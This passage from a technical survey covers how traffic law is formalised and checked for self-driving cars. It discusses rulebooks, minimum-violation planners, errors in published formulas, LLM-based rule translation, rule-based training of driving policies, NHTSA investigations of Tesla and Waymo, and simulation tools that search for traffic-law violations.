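Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the solution they used in nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority order. Each rule assigns every possible outcome a number, which is zero if the outcome complies and grows with the severity of the violation. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less.

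Take a car that is too fast to stop before an obstacle, and a rulebook with two rules:

| Outcome | Collision (higher rule) | Crossing a double solid line (lower rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane and hit the obstacle | 1 | 0 |
| Swerve across the line | 0 | 1 |

Swerving violates the line rule more, but it violates the higher-ranked collision rule less, so it is at least as good as staying. Staying is not at least as good as swerving, because it violates the collision rule more and no rule ranks above that one. Swerving is therefore strictly better. If the rulebook left the two rules unranked, neither outcome would be better than the other, and the manufacturer could choose. Censi and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage because a regulator can set the few priorities that matter and leave the rest open.

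Designers need to choose the scores as carefully as the ranking. If the speed rule gives 0 for compliance and 1 for any violation, a car that has to speed briefly gets the same score whether or not it slows down again. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess speed. For unavoidable collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

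In one of their experiments, the planner's choice depended on how the rulebook ranked collisions. They made the planner register two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed 12.9 m to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake and reduced the speed at impact. When collisions for which the car would be at fault ranked above collisions caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side, which avoided blame but made the crash harder. Censi and colleagues argue that engineers shouldn't set such priorities concerning safety and liability, which belong in regulations that follow a public debate.

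nuTonomy's production rulebook had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the law in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups, including rare cases such as not scaring farm animals.

### Planning the smallest violation

A planner still has to find the best outcome quickly. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that does this for fully ranked STL rules. It takes over only when an ordinary planner has found no path that satisfies every rule. Because it breaks rules deliberately, Halder and colleagues want a safety operator or a verification program to approve each path, with a fail-safe manoeuvre as the fallback.

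The cost of a rule is zero if the path satisfies it, and otherwise the size of its negative robustness. The planner compares paths as a dictionary orders words: the highest-ranked rule on which two paths differ decides. Taken literally, this makes tiny differences decisive. A path with costs (3.005, 100) beats one with costs (3.006, 2), although the first is far worse on the second rule. Halder and colleagues therefore sort each cost into a few levels and compare the levels. In their example with a broken-down car, avoiding a collision ranks above making progress, which ranks above staying in the lane:

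| Path | Collision | Progress | Lane | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the car and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes, but does not fully return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Passes, gets furthest, does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane, makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The planner minimizes a single combined cost, which is 32 times the collision level, plus 4 times the progress level, plus the lane level. The lane level never exceeds 3 and the progress level never exceeds 6, so a lower-priority rule cannot outweigh a higher-priority one.

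Setting the levels also requires engineers to make judgements that the law leaves open. The third path in the table makes slightly more progress than the second, so an exact comparison would rank it higher. But both fall into the same progress level, so the second path ranks higher because of the lane rule.

With ordinary robustness, the first two paths would score the same on the lane rule because they stray equally far from the lane, even though one returns to it. Halder and colleagues added a term for how long a violation lasts.

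The full test used 12 ranked specifications in 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. The method took 0.38 seconds on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for the usual approach of optimizing one rule after another, which found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. The planner works in steps of 0.2 seconds, so even 0.38 seconds is too slow to replan at every step. It also searches by sampling, so it is not guaranteed to find the best path.

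A harder problem is that a strict ranking never allows a large violation of one rule to outweigh a small violation of a higher-ranked rule. Staying in the lane is sixth on the list and yielding to vehicles with priority at an intersection is seventh. If the first five rules are unaffected, the planner will therefore accept the worst possible right-of-way violation to avoid the smallest measurable departure from the lane. Few drivers or judges would agree with that, and swapping the two rules would only reverse the problem. Weighted sums do allow a large violation of one rule to outweigh a small violation of another, but Halder and colleagues point out that suitable weights vary greatly from one scenario to the next.

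### Exceptions

With a ranking, the car still breaks the lower rule. An exception makes the same conduct lawful, which matters to a court or an insurer. Manas and Paschke write exceptions into the formulas themselves. Their basic rule for red lights, with shortened names, is:

G( at_intersection ∧ red_light → before_stop_line ∧ stopped )

A driver may have to cross the line to let an ambulance through, so they add an alternative:

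G( at_intersection ∧ red_light → (before_stop_line ∧ stopped) ∨ (priority_vehicle_behind ∧ crosses_stop_line) )

They tested this on a traffic scenario in which the ego vehicle crosses the line to make way for an emergency vehicle. They then edited the recording so that the ego vehicle stays still and the emergency vehicle runs into it, and they counted this version as a violation. The formula doesn't support that verdict, because a car that stands still just before the line satisfies the first alternative, whatever is behind it. The "or" permits the driver to cross but doesn't require it, so a duty to make way would need a separate rule.

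The exception is also too broad. Manas and Paschke say a fuller version might check for a flashing light or siren, but they omit this for brevity. As printed, the formula lets a driver cross on red for any ambulance behind them, even one returning to its garage. Evaluating a rule took about 2.7 seconds on average, so they suggest checking exceptions only when something like a priority vehicle or a pedestrian is present.

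Writing exceptions into the rules works best where the law already states them. Halder and colleagues consider it cumbersome, and often intractable, to list every combination of circumstances in which one rule should give way to another. A developer could write the statutory exceptions into the formulas and rank the rules to handle other conflicts. If the car then breaks a lower-ranked rule, its owner would have to rely on something like the doctrine of necessity, which can excuse a violation that prevents greater harm.

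### Mistakes in formulas

The red-light exception is one of several published formulas that differ from what their authors meant. Another is the predicate for unnecessary braking that Maierhofer and colleagues use in R_G2. In words, their definition is:

A vehicle brakes unnecessarily if and only if (its acceleration is negative → (A or B)).

A covers abrupt braking with no vehicle ahead. B covers braking much harder than the vehicle ahead while the distance to it is safe. The arrow causes a problem because the same paper defines "a → b" as "not a, or b", which is true whenever a is false. If a car drives at constant speed or speeds up, its acceleration is not negative, so the implication is true and the car is "braking unnecessarily". Since R_G2 forbids unnecessary braking at every moment, a car could comply only by braking for the entire drive.

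The brackets in part A are also wrong. As printed, A is true unless there is a vehicle ahead in the same lane and the ego vehicle is braking abruptly. On an empty road, A is therefore true however gently the ego vehicle brakes.

The paper's plain-language description makes the intended meaning clear, and replacing the arrow with "and" and moving a bracket would make the formula match it. The program that Maierhofer and colleagues ran must have differed from the printed formula, because 94.9% of vehicles complied with R_G2. Their test on recorded traffic checked that program, so it could not have revealed the error in the formula. A developer who works from the paper would copy the faulty formula.

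The work of Halder and colleagues contains a smaller mismatch. Their printed rule for ambulances requires the ego vehicle to be "shifted to left", but in their simulation the vehicle moves right to let the ambulance pass.

Wan, Wang and colleagues address such errors in *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* by combining equivalence checking with model checking. In equivalence checking, a program searches for a situation in which two versions of a rule give different results. If no such situation exists, the versions are interchangeable. For the printed and corrected braking predicates, a car at constant speed would be a counterexample.

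In model checking, a program checks whether a formula holds in every possible run of a simplified model, such as a road with two cars that can each accelerate, brake or hold their speed. If the formula fails, the program returns a run that violates it. An engineer can use this to test whether a rule has the expected consequences, for example that a car at constant speed on an empty road never brakes unnecessarily. The printed predicate would fail that test.

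Neither technique compares a formula with the statute. Two versions of a rule can be equivalent because they share the same misreading, and model checking covers only the consequences somebody thought to write down. With the ambulance exception, for example, somebody has to know that drivers must make way before they can test whether the formula requires it.

### Laws that vary and change

A formula is correct only for a particular place and period. Most US states allow a right turn on red, while some countries forbid it. Local limits can differ between cities in the same country. Amendments take effect on fixed dates, so a program that checks an old recording must use the law in force on the day of the drive.

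Censi and colleagues propose a base rulebook that each region extends with its own rules and priorities. They prove that adding a rule at the bottom of the ranking never reverses an existing preference between two outcomes. Inserting a rule higher up can reverse such preferences, so if a legislature introduces an important new rule, engineers may have to re-examine decisions unrelated to it.

Rewriting formulas by hand for every jurisdiction would be slow, so several groups have turned to large language models. In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) gave a model two worked examples of traffic rules, each with step-by-step reasoning and a finished formula, and asked it to translate further rules into MTL. They intended a person to select or edit the results. The output contains predicates such as "keep_lane_speed_limit", and somebody still has to define these in terms of speeds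 and positions and choose the thresholds.

One of the two worked examples given to the model contains a translation error. The rule is that a driver who wants to overtake should signal for t seconds beforehand, and the formula is G(overtake → P[0,t] turn_signal). Manas and colleagues define P as true if something held at some moment in the interval, so a single flash of the indicator satisfies the formula. Requiring the signal for the full t seconds would take an operator that means "at every moment in the interval". A model that learns from this example may repeat the mistake wherever a rule contains a duration.

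Some more recent systems translate rules into forms other than temporal logic. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) turns traffic rules into Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a two-stage system that produces written instructions for each traffic situation. They divided four Chinese traffic laws and a national standard into 310 provisions and drew up 227 tags for traffic situations, such as "T-intersection".

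In the first, a language model decides which tags apply to each provision. Training leaves the model fixed and adjusts only a short sequence of numerical inputs for each tag. Jian and colleagues measured recall, the share of correct tags the model found, and precision, the share of its chosen tags that were correct. The F1 score combines the two and has a maximum of 1.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
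|---|---|---|---|
| Model without further help | 0.956 | 0.193 | 0.304 |
| Best baseline (model that first looks up relevant passages) | 0.925 | 0.397 | 0.513 |
| Jian and colleagues | 0.953 | 0.763 | 0.804 |

The improvement is large, but about a quarter of the chosen tags are still wrong. These errors matter because the system retrieves a provision only if all its tags fit the situation. If the model wrongly attaches "crosswalk" to a general duty to give way, the system will fail to retrieve that duty wherever there is no crosswalk.

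In the second stage, the model turns the retrieved provisions into lists of what the car must and must not do. Jian and colleagues tested this on 5,897 recorded Chinese traffic scenarios, which they reduced to 896 distinct combinations of tags. They compared the model's text with instructions they had derived by hand. The system scored 0.733 for duties and 0.772 for prohibitions on single-word overlap, about twice as high as the best baselines (0.364 and 0.390).

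These scores measure similarity of wording, not legal correctness. Suppose the right answer is "keep a distance of at least 100 metres" and the model writes 10 metres. Seven of the eight words match, for a score of 0.875, which is above the system's average. A correct instruction in different words can score poorly. Jian and colleagues also report a measure that compares meanings, with scores of 0.590 and 0.695, but it also measures resemblance, and a sentence with one wrong number still resembles the right one. A stronger test would have lawyers judge whether each instruction is correct and complete, or would compare verdicts on actual drives.

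At a national competition in China, Jian and colleagues installed a compliance monitor based on their system in the vehicles of 20 research teams. The cars drove on real roads among simulated traffic, through 15 urban scenarios. More than half of the driving systems failed to yield properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians on crosswalks, and 85% crossed or straddled lane markings illegally. Experts confirmed the monitor's results, which is better evidence of legal correctness than word overlap, but confirming reported violations doesn't reveal how many the monitor missed. The scenarios were meant to provoke violations, so the 85% isn't an estimate of how often these systems break the law in ordinary traffic.

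## How often learned driving policies break traffic rules, and what training on the rules changes

Few research groups grade driving policies with a compliance monitor like the one that Jian and colleagues installed at the Chinese competition. The usual scores measure how often the car arrives, how often it collides and how efficiently it drives. Many simulators that replay recorded traffic don't represent most signs as objects, so no program can detect when a car drives past a no-entry sign.

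*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual scores with explicit checks of traffic-sign rules. Among the eight planners tested as published, a learned planner called CaRL had the best driving score and reached its destination most often, in 73.7% of runs. It also had the worst record on signs, obeying the sign and reaching its destination in only 2.9% of runs. Across the eight, planners with better driving scores tended to comply less, with a rank correlation of about −0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1. Five of the eight are variants of a single model, so this pattern rests on only four different designs.

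### A benchmark built on traffic signs

Smirnova and colleagues took 34 signs from the Russian traffic code and wrote a program to detect violations of each. They used the Russian code because it follows the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals. The share of these signs with an equivalent in the six other countries they examined ranges from 84% (France) to 100% (Turkey). Some signs share a test, which leaves 29 types of scenario. For example, a sign that ends a speed limit makes sense only with the one that starts it. Each type has 100 road layouts from maps of Moscow, 80 for training and 20 for testing, and each layout has ten variants with different traffic and starting speeds, for a total of 5,800 test scenarios.

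The scenarios give the planner an incentive to break the rule. Where a sign prohibits using a road, the route along that road is shorter than the legal route to the destination. At a give-way sign, the simulator releases a convoy on the main road just as the ego vehicle arrives.

A run succeeds only if the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination. Without the second condition, a car that crashed before reaching the sign would count as compliant. The table gives the success rate by type of rule for some of the 17 planners.

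| Planner | Priority | Speed | Obstacles | Routing | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written car-following model (best variant) | 17.4% | 34.6% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| PPO (learned by trial and error) | 3.0% | 17.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| CaRL (learned by trial and error) | 2.0% | 10.2% | 3.7% | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| PlanT-2 (learned by imitation) | 5.8% | 29.8% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| PlanT-2 after training on the rules | 57.2% | 96.2% | 90.8% | 58.4% | 72.3% |
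| CaRL with rule-based overrides | 80.6% | 95.2% | 87.9% | 68.5% | 80.0% |

"Priority" covers giving way at intersections, roundabouts and crosswalks. "Obstacles" includes detours, blocked roads and bus lanes, and "routing" includes no-entry signs, one-way streets and prohibited turns.

The first four rows don't show that learned policies would ignore nineteen out of twenty signs on the road, because none of these planners had explicit access to the traffic rules. The zeros for routing follow almost directly from the test's design, since a planner that takes the shortest route without knowing about the sign will break the rule. Many runs also failed for other reasons. PlanT-2 reached its destination in only 56.1% of all runs, including those in which it disobeyed the sign.

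The planners also received a symbolic scene, with the positions of roads, vehicles and signs, instead of camera images. The results are therefore weak evidence of how an end-to-end policy like Tesla's would do. Such a policy can at least see signs, but it can also misread them, and the benchmark leaves out such errors. The benchmark covers only rules posted on signs, usually one at a time.

### Training on compliant examples

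To produce examples of lawful driving, Smirnova and colleagues added overrides to the eight standard planners, such as hard braking before a stop line. They ran all eight in each training scenario, discarded the runs that broke the rule or didn't reach the destination, and kept up to two of the rest, chosen for speed and comfort. They then trained PlanT-2 to imitate these 36,828 runs. They also gave the model new inputs for the type of each sign, the number on it and which sign is still in force.

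The rise from 5.9% to 72.3% thus reflects both new training and new information. To separate the two, Smirnova and colleagues ran the trained planner with the signs in place but their type hidden. In a sample of 580 test scenarios, its success rate fell from 72.8% to 15.4%. Most of the improvement therefore depends on knowing the sign's type, though even without this information the trained planner did better than the original PlanT-2.

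In most of the remaining failures, the trained planner obeyed the sign but didn't reach its destination. This happened in 24.7% of the 5,800 test runs, while the planner broke the rule in only 3.4%. For one sign, it always complied but had a success rate of 36.0%, because many runs ended in a collision or off the road. The planner had the most trouble with yielding, complying about 81% of the time at crosswalks and roundabouts.

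The 3.4% figure may be too low. In the sample of 580 scenarios from the same test set, the planner with full information broke the rule 9.7% of the time. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the paper doesn't explain it. Even 3.4% is one violation in every 29 runs, although these scenarios are harder than an average encounter with a sign.

### Rewarding compliance

Imitation can only teach a policy what its examples contain. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) let a policy propose several actions and rewarded those that complied with the UK Highway Code. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that receives images and text and produces actions. Its inputs are a front-camera image, a written description of the car's speed and other data,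 and a navigation instruction. It outputs throttle and steering, along with a written explanation.

Dagda and colleagues turned parts of the Highway Code into three checks:

- **Speed (Rule 125).** The car must stay below the lowest of four thresholds, for road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility.
- **Following distance (Rule 126).** The gap must be at least a basic stopping distance times the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road surface and type of vehicle.
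- **Priority (Rules H1 and H2).** The car must start to slow down for certain road users, such as a pedestrian at a zebra crossing.

These definitions involve the same kind of choices as the motorway rules. The second check uses only the largest factor, so it requires no more distance for fog on a wet road than for the worse of the two conditions alone.

A second vision-language model, which training leaves unchanged, looks at the same camera image and fills in predicates such as "the road is wet". A logic program called PyReason uses them to work out which rules apply. For every proposed action, a simple model of the car's motion predicts its state a short time later, and the program checks that state against the rules. The action then receives the reward

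R = (1/n) Σ s_r + 0.05 · (n_pass/n) − ‖a − a\*‖²

Here n is the number of rules that apply, s_r is +1 if the action satisfies rule r and −1 if it violates the rule, and n_pass is the number of rules satisfied. The last term is the squared difference between the proposed action a and the action a\* that an expert driving program took in the same situation in the CARLA simulator.

Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a zebra crossing, only the priority rule applies, and the expert kept the throttle at 0.5. Copying the expert breaks the rule and earns a reward of −1. Releasing the throttle earns 1 + 0.05 − 0.25 = 0.80 if it slows the car enough to satisfy the rule. For each image, the policy tries four actions, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely, so the policy can learn to yield where the expert didn't.

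Dagda and colleagues tested the policy on about 3,600 images it hadn't trained on. The table below converts their scores for individual rules into the share of relevant images in which the policy complied.

| Check | After imitation only | After the best form of rule training |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 96% | 100% |
| Following distance | 87% | 90% |
| Priority | 0% | 100% |
| Overall pass rate | 92.9% | 97.6% |

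Before rule training, the policy passed 92.9% of the test overall, even though it failed to yield in every image that required it. Those images must have been too rare to affect the total much. After rule training, the policy passed 97.6% overall but still broke a following-distance rule about one time in ten.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the rules. Before rule training, the policy imitated the expert poorly, with an average throttle error of 47%. This fell to 19% during rule training because the reward also penalizes deviations from the expert. Dagda and colleagues don't report a run with only that penalty, which would have shown the effect of better imitation. They did test removing one rule at a time from the reward. Removing the priority rule raised priority violations from 0% to 6.1%, but removing the speed rule also raised them to 5.4%, and removing the distance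 rule raised them to 4.4%. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that each rule mainly teaches its own behaviour.

### Learning the checker's mistakes

The same program rewarded this policy during training and graded it in the test. If the program evaluates a situation incorrectly, the policy can learn that error and get a higher pass rate as a result.

The results for icy roads may be an example. After imitation, the policy complied with the speed rule in only 43.6% of icy-road images, and rule training raised this to 100%. Dagda and colleagues take this as evidence that the expert's driving sometimes broke the rules. But they describe their simulated data as covering clear and rainy weather, and don't mention ice. The second model may have misclassified wet roads as icy, in which case the policy learned to slow down whenever that model classified the road as icy.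 Driving too slowly in the rain is fairly harmless, but failing to detect a hazard wouldn't be. If the model fails to detect a pedestrian in dark clothing, the program treats the priority rule as irrelevant, so the policy gets no penalty for driving on and the test doesn't record a violation.

CARLA provides the true state of the road and the position of every pedestrian, so a second checker could use them to grade the policy. Dagda and colleagues don't report such a test, or an error rate for the predicates.

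A policy can also satisfy the checks in unwanted ways. In most situations a slower car does better on all three checks, and the reward includes nothing for reaching the destination. The policy from the best-scoring form of training braked in 38.7% of straight-road driving and accelerated in 4%, compared with about 30% and about 10% for the other two forms. It may be sensibly cautious, or it may barely make progress. Finding out would require a closed-loop test, which Dagda and colleagues leave to future work. Their priority check looks only at whether the car begins to slow down, so a car that brakes briefly and then drives through the crossing could pass at the moment it brakes.

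The traffic-sign benchmark avoids some of these problems because the car has to complete its route on streets it hasn't seen before. But the programs that selected the training examples also graded the result, so a gap in one of the 34 checkers would affect both the selection and the grading.

Even with a perfect checker, a pass rate describes only the situations tested. If a policy commits no violations in 250 independent trials, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Consecutive images from one drive are strongly correlated, so they support a weaker conclusion than the same number of independent trials.

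### Giving the policy a rule as input

Both methods build a fixed set of rules into the network's weights, so a change in the law could require retraining. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *Logic-VLA* by giving the policy an STL formula along with its ordinary instruction, so that a user could change the rule without changing the policy. *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (2026) lists several related systems, including some that generate whole trajectories from a formula.

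Wang and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated quadcopter that flies to a series of places in a warehouse. One network turns the formula into a graph of its operators and thresholds, then into numbers that the policy receives with the camera images. The policy first learns to imitate flights that satisfied their given formula. It then trains on pairs of similar flights, one that satisfied the formula and one that violated it, and learns to prefer the first.

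| Formulas in the test | Satisfied, original policy | Satisfied, Logic-VLA | Task completed, original policy | Task completed, Logic-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 41.3% | 82.0% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| New numbers, familiar structure | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% | 92.2% |
| New structure | 56.8% | 82.0% | 89.3% | 87.5% |

The original policy never received the formulas, so it satisfied about half of them by chance. Logic-VLA satisfied many more, including formulas absent from its training, and performed the task almost as well. It still broke the rule in 18 to 25% of flights, which would be far too often for a traffic rule such as stopping at red lights.

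Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding robustness directly. With the stronger of two reward settings, the policy satisfied 78.8% of the familiar formulas but completed its task in only 45.0% of flights. Robustness keeps growing after a rule is satisfied, so the policy is rewarded for ever larger margins. Under a limit of 13.9 m/s, a car with the same incentive would get a higher reward at 5 m/s than at 13 m/s, although both speeds are legal. Comparing pairs of flights works better because it trains the policy to satisfy the rule without rewarding it for a larger margin.

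Traffic law would be a harder test. The formulas in this experiment only compare the quadcopter's position with fixed thresholds, and Wang and colleagues assume that the formulas never conflict with the task. A right-of-way rule also depends on where other road users are and what they are doing, which the policy would have to recognize from its cameras.

### Violations on public roads

Evidence from real roads comes mainly from complaints, crash reports and videos. In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software (FSD), which drives the car under a human driver's supervision. NHTSA's opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers about 2.9 million vehicles and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires. The incidents led to 23 reported injuries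 and no deaths.

Most of the reports concern cars that ran a red light or entered an oncoming lane. Six red-light incidents ended in a crash, and in at least some of them the car appears to have stopped completely before it drove through the red light. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there.

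By December 2025 NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 reports under its crash-reporting order and 4 media reports, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). These counts don't give a violation rate, because many drivers never file a complaint and the agency still had to ask Tesla how many miles its cars had driven with FSD engaged. The human drivers in the motorway recordings also broke rules often, so a useful comparison would need rates for people and software on similar roads.

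The reports also don't isolate the learned policy, because the investigation covers all versions of FSD, including those older than Tesla's end-to-end network. For each crash, NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and includes how the software classified the traffic signal, whether that classification was correct, and what the software planned to do. Investigators could use this to distinguish cases where the software misclassified a red light as green from cases where it classified the light correctly and the car drove on anyway. Tesla still faced the red-light investigation in March 2026, according to Newsday.

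US states generally require drivers to stop when a school bus is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report that a Waymo driverless taxi had failed to remain stopped for a school bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year.

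Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December to update their software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, the fault affected software released from 20 August 2025 until a new release on 5 November, and none of the passes led to a collision. The dates suggest that an update introduced the problem, which is a reason to repeat compliance tests after every change to the software.

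The recall didn't end the violations. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus that was loading students. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that a remote human agent had answered "No" to a question from the car before it drove on. At least part of the error was therefore human, and testing the driving policy alone would have missed that part. The board later added a 25 March incident to its investigation, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

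A more recent case is only an allegation so far. In September 2026, a petitioner asked NHTSA to investigate Tesla's Robotaxis for speeding in active school zones and supplied links to three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that the agency began evaluating the petition in October and had not yet decided whether to grant it.

### Who has to obey the law

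A driver using FSD remains fully responsible for obeying traffic law, so NHTSA's investigation of Tesla focuses on whether the software acts too suddenly for the driver to intervene.

Since July 2026, a California law, AB 1777, has allowed police to send the manufacturer of a driverless taxi a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", because there is no driver to ticket. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues and can suspend permits for driverless cars, also learns of the notices. A notice records what the car allegedly did regardless of the cause, which could be a learned policy, a wrong map or a remote operator's mistake.

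Other rules apply before a vehicle reaches the road. UN Regulation No. 157, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires an active automated lane-keeping system to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it is driving, and specifies no acceptable rate of violations. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is more lenient. It requires a self-driving vehicle to be able to travel "safely and legally", but a vehicle travels legally under the Act if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. A manufacturer could use a measured violation rate as evidence under the UK test, although the Act doesn't specify how low the rate must be.

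## Searching simulations for violations

A manufacturer that wants a low violation rate has to find violations before they happen on the road. It can do this in a simulator through falsification, which is the search for a trace that breaks the specification.

The search program describes each scenario by a list of numbers, such as the starting positions and speeds of other cars or the time when a light changes. After each simulation, a monitor computes the trace's robustness. The program treats the search as an optimization problem, adjusting the numbers to make robustness as small as possible, and stops once robustness falls below zero.

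### One search, step by step

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrate the method with a standard test problem, a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The rule is that the speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. The search program controls the pedals:

1. It picks ten numbers, namely the throttle at seven evenly spaced times over 50 seconds and the brake pressure at three.
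2. The simulator fills in the values between those times and runs the car.
3. The monitor subtracts the top speed in the first 20 seconds from 120.
4. If the result is negative, the search stops. Otherwise the program picks ten new numbers, using the results so far.

Suppose the program tries full throttle at the first three times, no throttle afterwards and no braking. The car reaches 119.6 within the window, so the robustness is about +0.4. The third time is at 16.7 seconds and the fourth at 25, so the throttle is already falling before 20 seconds. With full throttle at all seven times, the car reaches 120.2, so the robustness is about −0.2 and the program has found a violation.

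The search program uses only the numbers it chose and the resulting trace, so engineers can run it on both hand-written systems and neural networks. *MARL-OT* (2025) tests one driver that follows a fixed rule-based model and another that is a network trained by trial and error. It searches for dangerous interactions with several surrounding vehicles in the MetaDrive simulator.

### Why the minimum is hard to find

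Robustness depends on the worst moment of a drive. Changing the rest of the drive doesn't affect it until another moment becomes the worst, and then it suddenly depends on different inputs. Gradient-based methods therefore work poorly. Some rules often provide no gradient to follow. Four of the transmission rules concern which gear the car is in, and gears change in whole steps. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues explain that robustness therefore levels off at fixed values, such as 0.5, which makes violations of these rules harder to find.

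A search can also get stuck in a local minimum. Suppose the program varies when a pedestrian steps onto a crossing. Stepping out slightly later leaves the car less room, so the margin shrinks, but once the pedestrian steps out behind the car, the margin jumps back up. If the policy brakes just in time in the worst of these cases, the program finds a small positive minimum. The fault might appear only when a parked van hides the pedestrian, and small changes in timing would never lead the search to that scenario.

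Trying scenarios at random avoids this trap but can take far too long. In the transmission example, random search found no violation in ten runs of 1,500 simulations each, although flooring the pedal breaks the rule. About six of the ten numbers affect the first 20 seconds, and a violation requires all six to be near one end of their range. If each had to fall in the most extreme tenth, one random attempt in a million would succeed.

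### Searches aimed at traffic law

Early search tools for automated driving mostly looked for collisions. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) searched for violations of Chinese traffic law by Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. It expressed the laws in a form of STL whose variables, such as "traffic light ahead", describe the scene from the driver's position, so the same formula works on any map.

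Before searching, LawBreaker splits each rule into the ways of breaking it. A driver can break the rule "whenever a or b holds, c must hold" in two ways, either when a holds but c doesn't or when b holds but c doesn't. Splitting the testable laws produced 82 such ways. For each one, the program computes the robustness of the violation, so here a higher number means the driver is closer to breaking the rule. With a limit of 80 km/h, a top speed of 85 scores +5.

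The search is a genetic algorithm. It starts with 20 random scenarios, keeps those that come closest to a violation it hasn't found yet, recombines their settings, and randomly changes speeds, positions and weather. After 20 generations it has run 420 scenarios.

Apollo broke 14 of the 24 rules tested, and 173 of the scenarios also ended in an accident. Sun and colleagues write that the violations caused these accidents, but their criterion only requires both to occur in the same run. Apollo 6.0, which uses a deep-learning model in its decisions, broke all 14, and the older, fully programmed version 5.0 broke 12. LawBreaker found on average about 23 of the 82 ways of breaking the rules per run, while random search found 20 in 420 scenarios, so most of the violations LawBreaker found were easy to find.

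Some of these reported violations may not break the law. Article 38 of the Chinese regulations, as Sun and colleagues translate it, *allows* vehicles to pass on a green light. Their formula *requires* a car near the stop line to start moving within two time steps, unless a vehicle or pedestrian with priority is ahead. In one case, Apollo stayed behind a stationary vehicle at a green light, which they count as a violation of Article 38. The article doesn't forbid waiting, though perhaps Apollo should have driven around the vehicle. A search program finds scenarios that break the formula, so somebody still has to compare each one with the law.

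Two later tools improved the search. *Testing Automated Driving Systems by Breaking Many Laws Efficiently* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2023) presented ABLE, which targeted 81 ways of breaking Chinese law and 43 ways of breaking Singaporean law. It builds on GFlowNets, networks that learn to generate many different high-scoring results instead of a single best one, and it updates its targets during the search. ABLE made Apollo 6.0 break 17% more laws than the best earlier tool did, and Apollo 7.0 break 25% more.

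*VioHawk* (2024) translates each law into areas of the map that the car must not enter at a given moment, such as an intersection while the light is red. The program then changes the scenario to draw the car into the forbidden area. On a benchmark of 42 known violation scenarios, VioHawk reproduced 3.1 to 13.3 times as many violations as earlier tools in the same time. It also found 9 previously unknown violations in Apollo 7.0 and 8 in Apollo 8.0.

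Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, extended this idea in a tool called SLaFE. A language model works out the forbidden area and the necessary conditions from the text of the law. The search then shares promising scenarios between similar rules, such as those about parking near a crosswalk and near a stop sign. Liu and colleagues gave SLaFE and six older tools the same computing time to make Apollo 7.0 break ten Chinese and US rules:

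| Search tool | Rules for which it found a violation |
|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer and DriveFuzz (mainly search for collisions) | 0 each |
| AutoFuzz (collisions and basic rules) | 1 |
| LawBreaker | 2 |
| ABLE | 3 |
| VioHawk | 9 |
| SLaFE | 10 |

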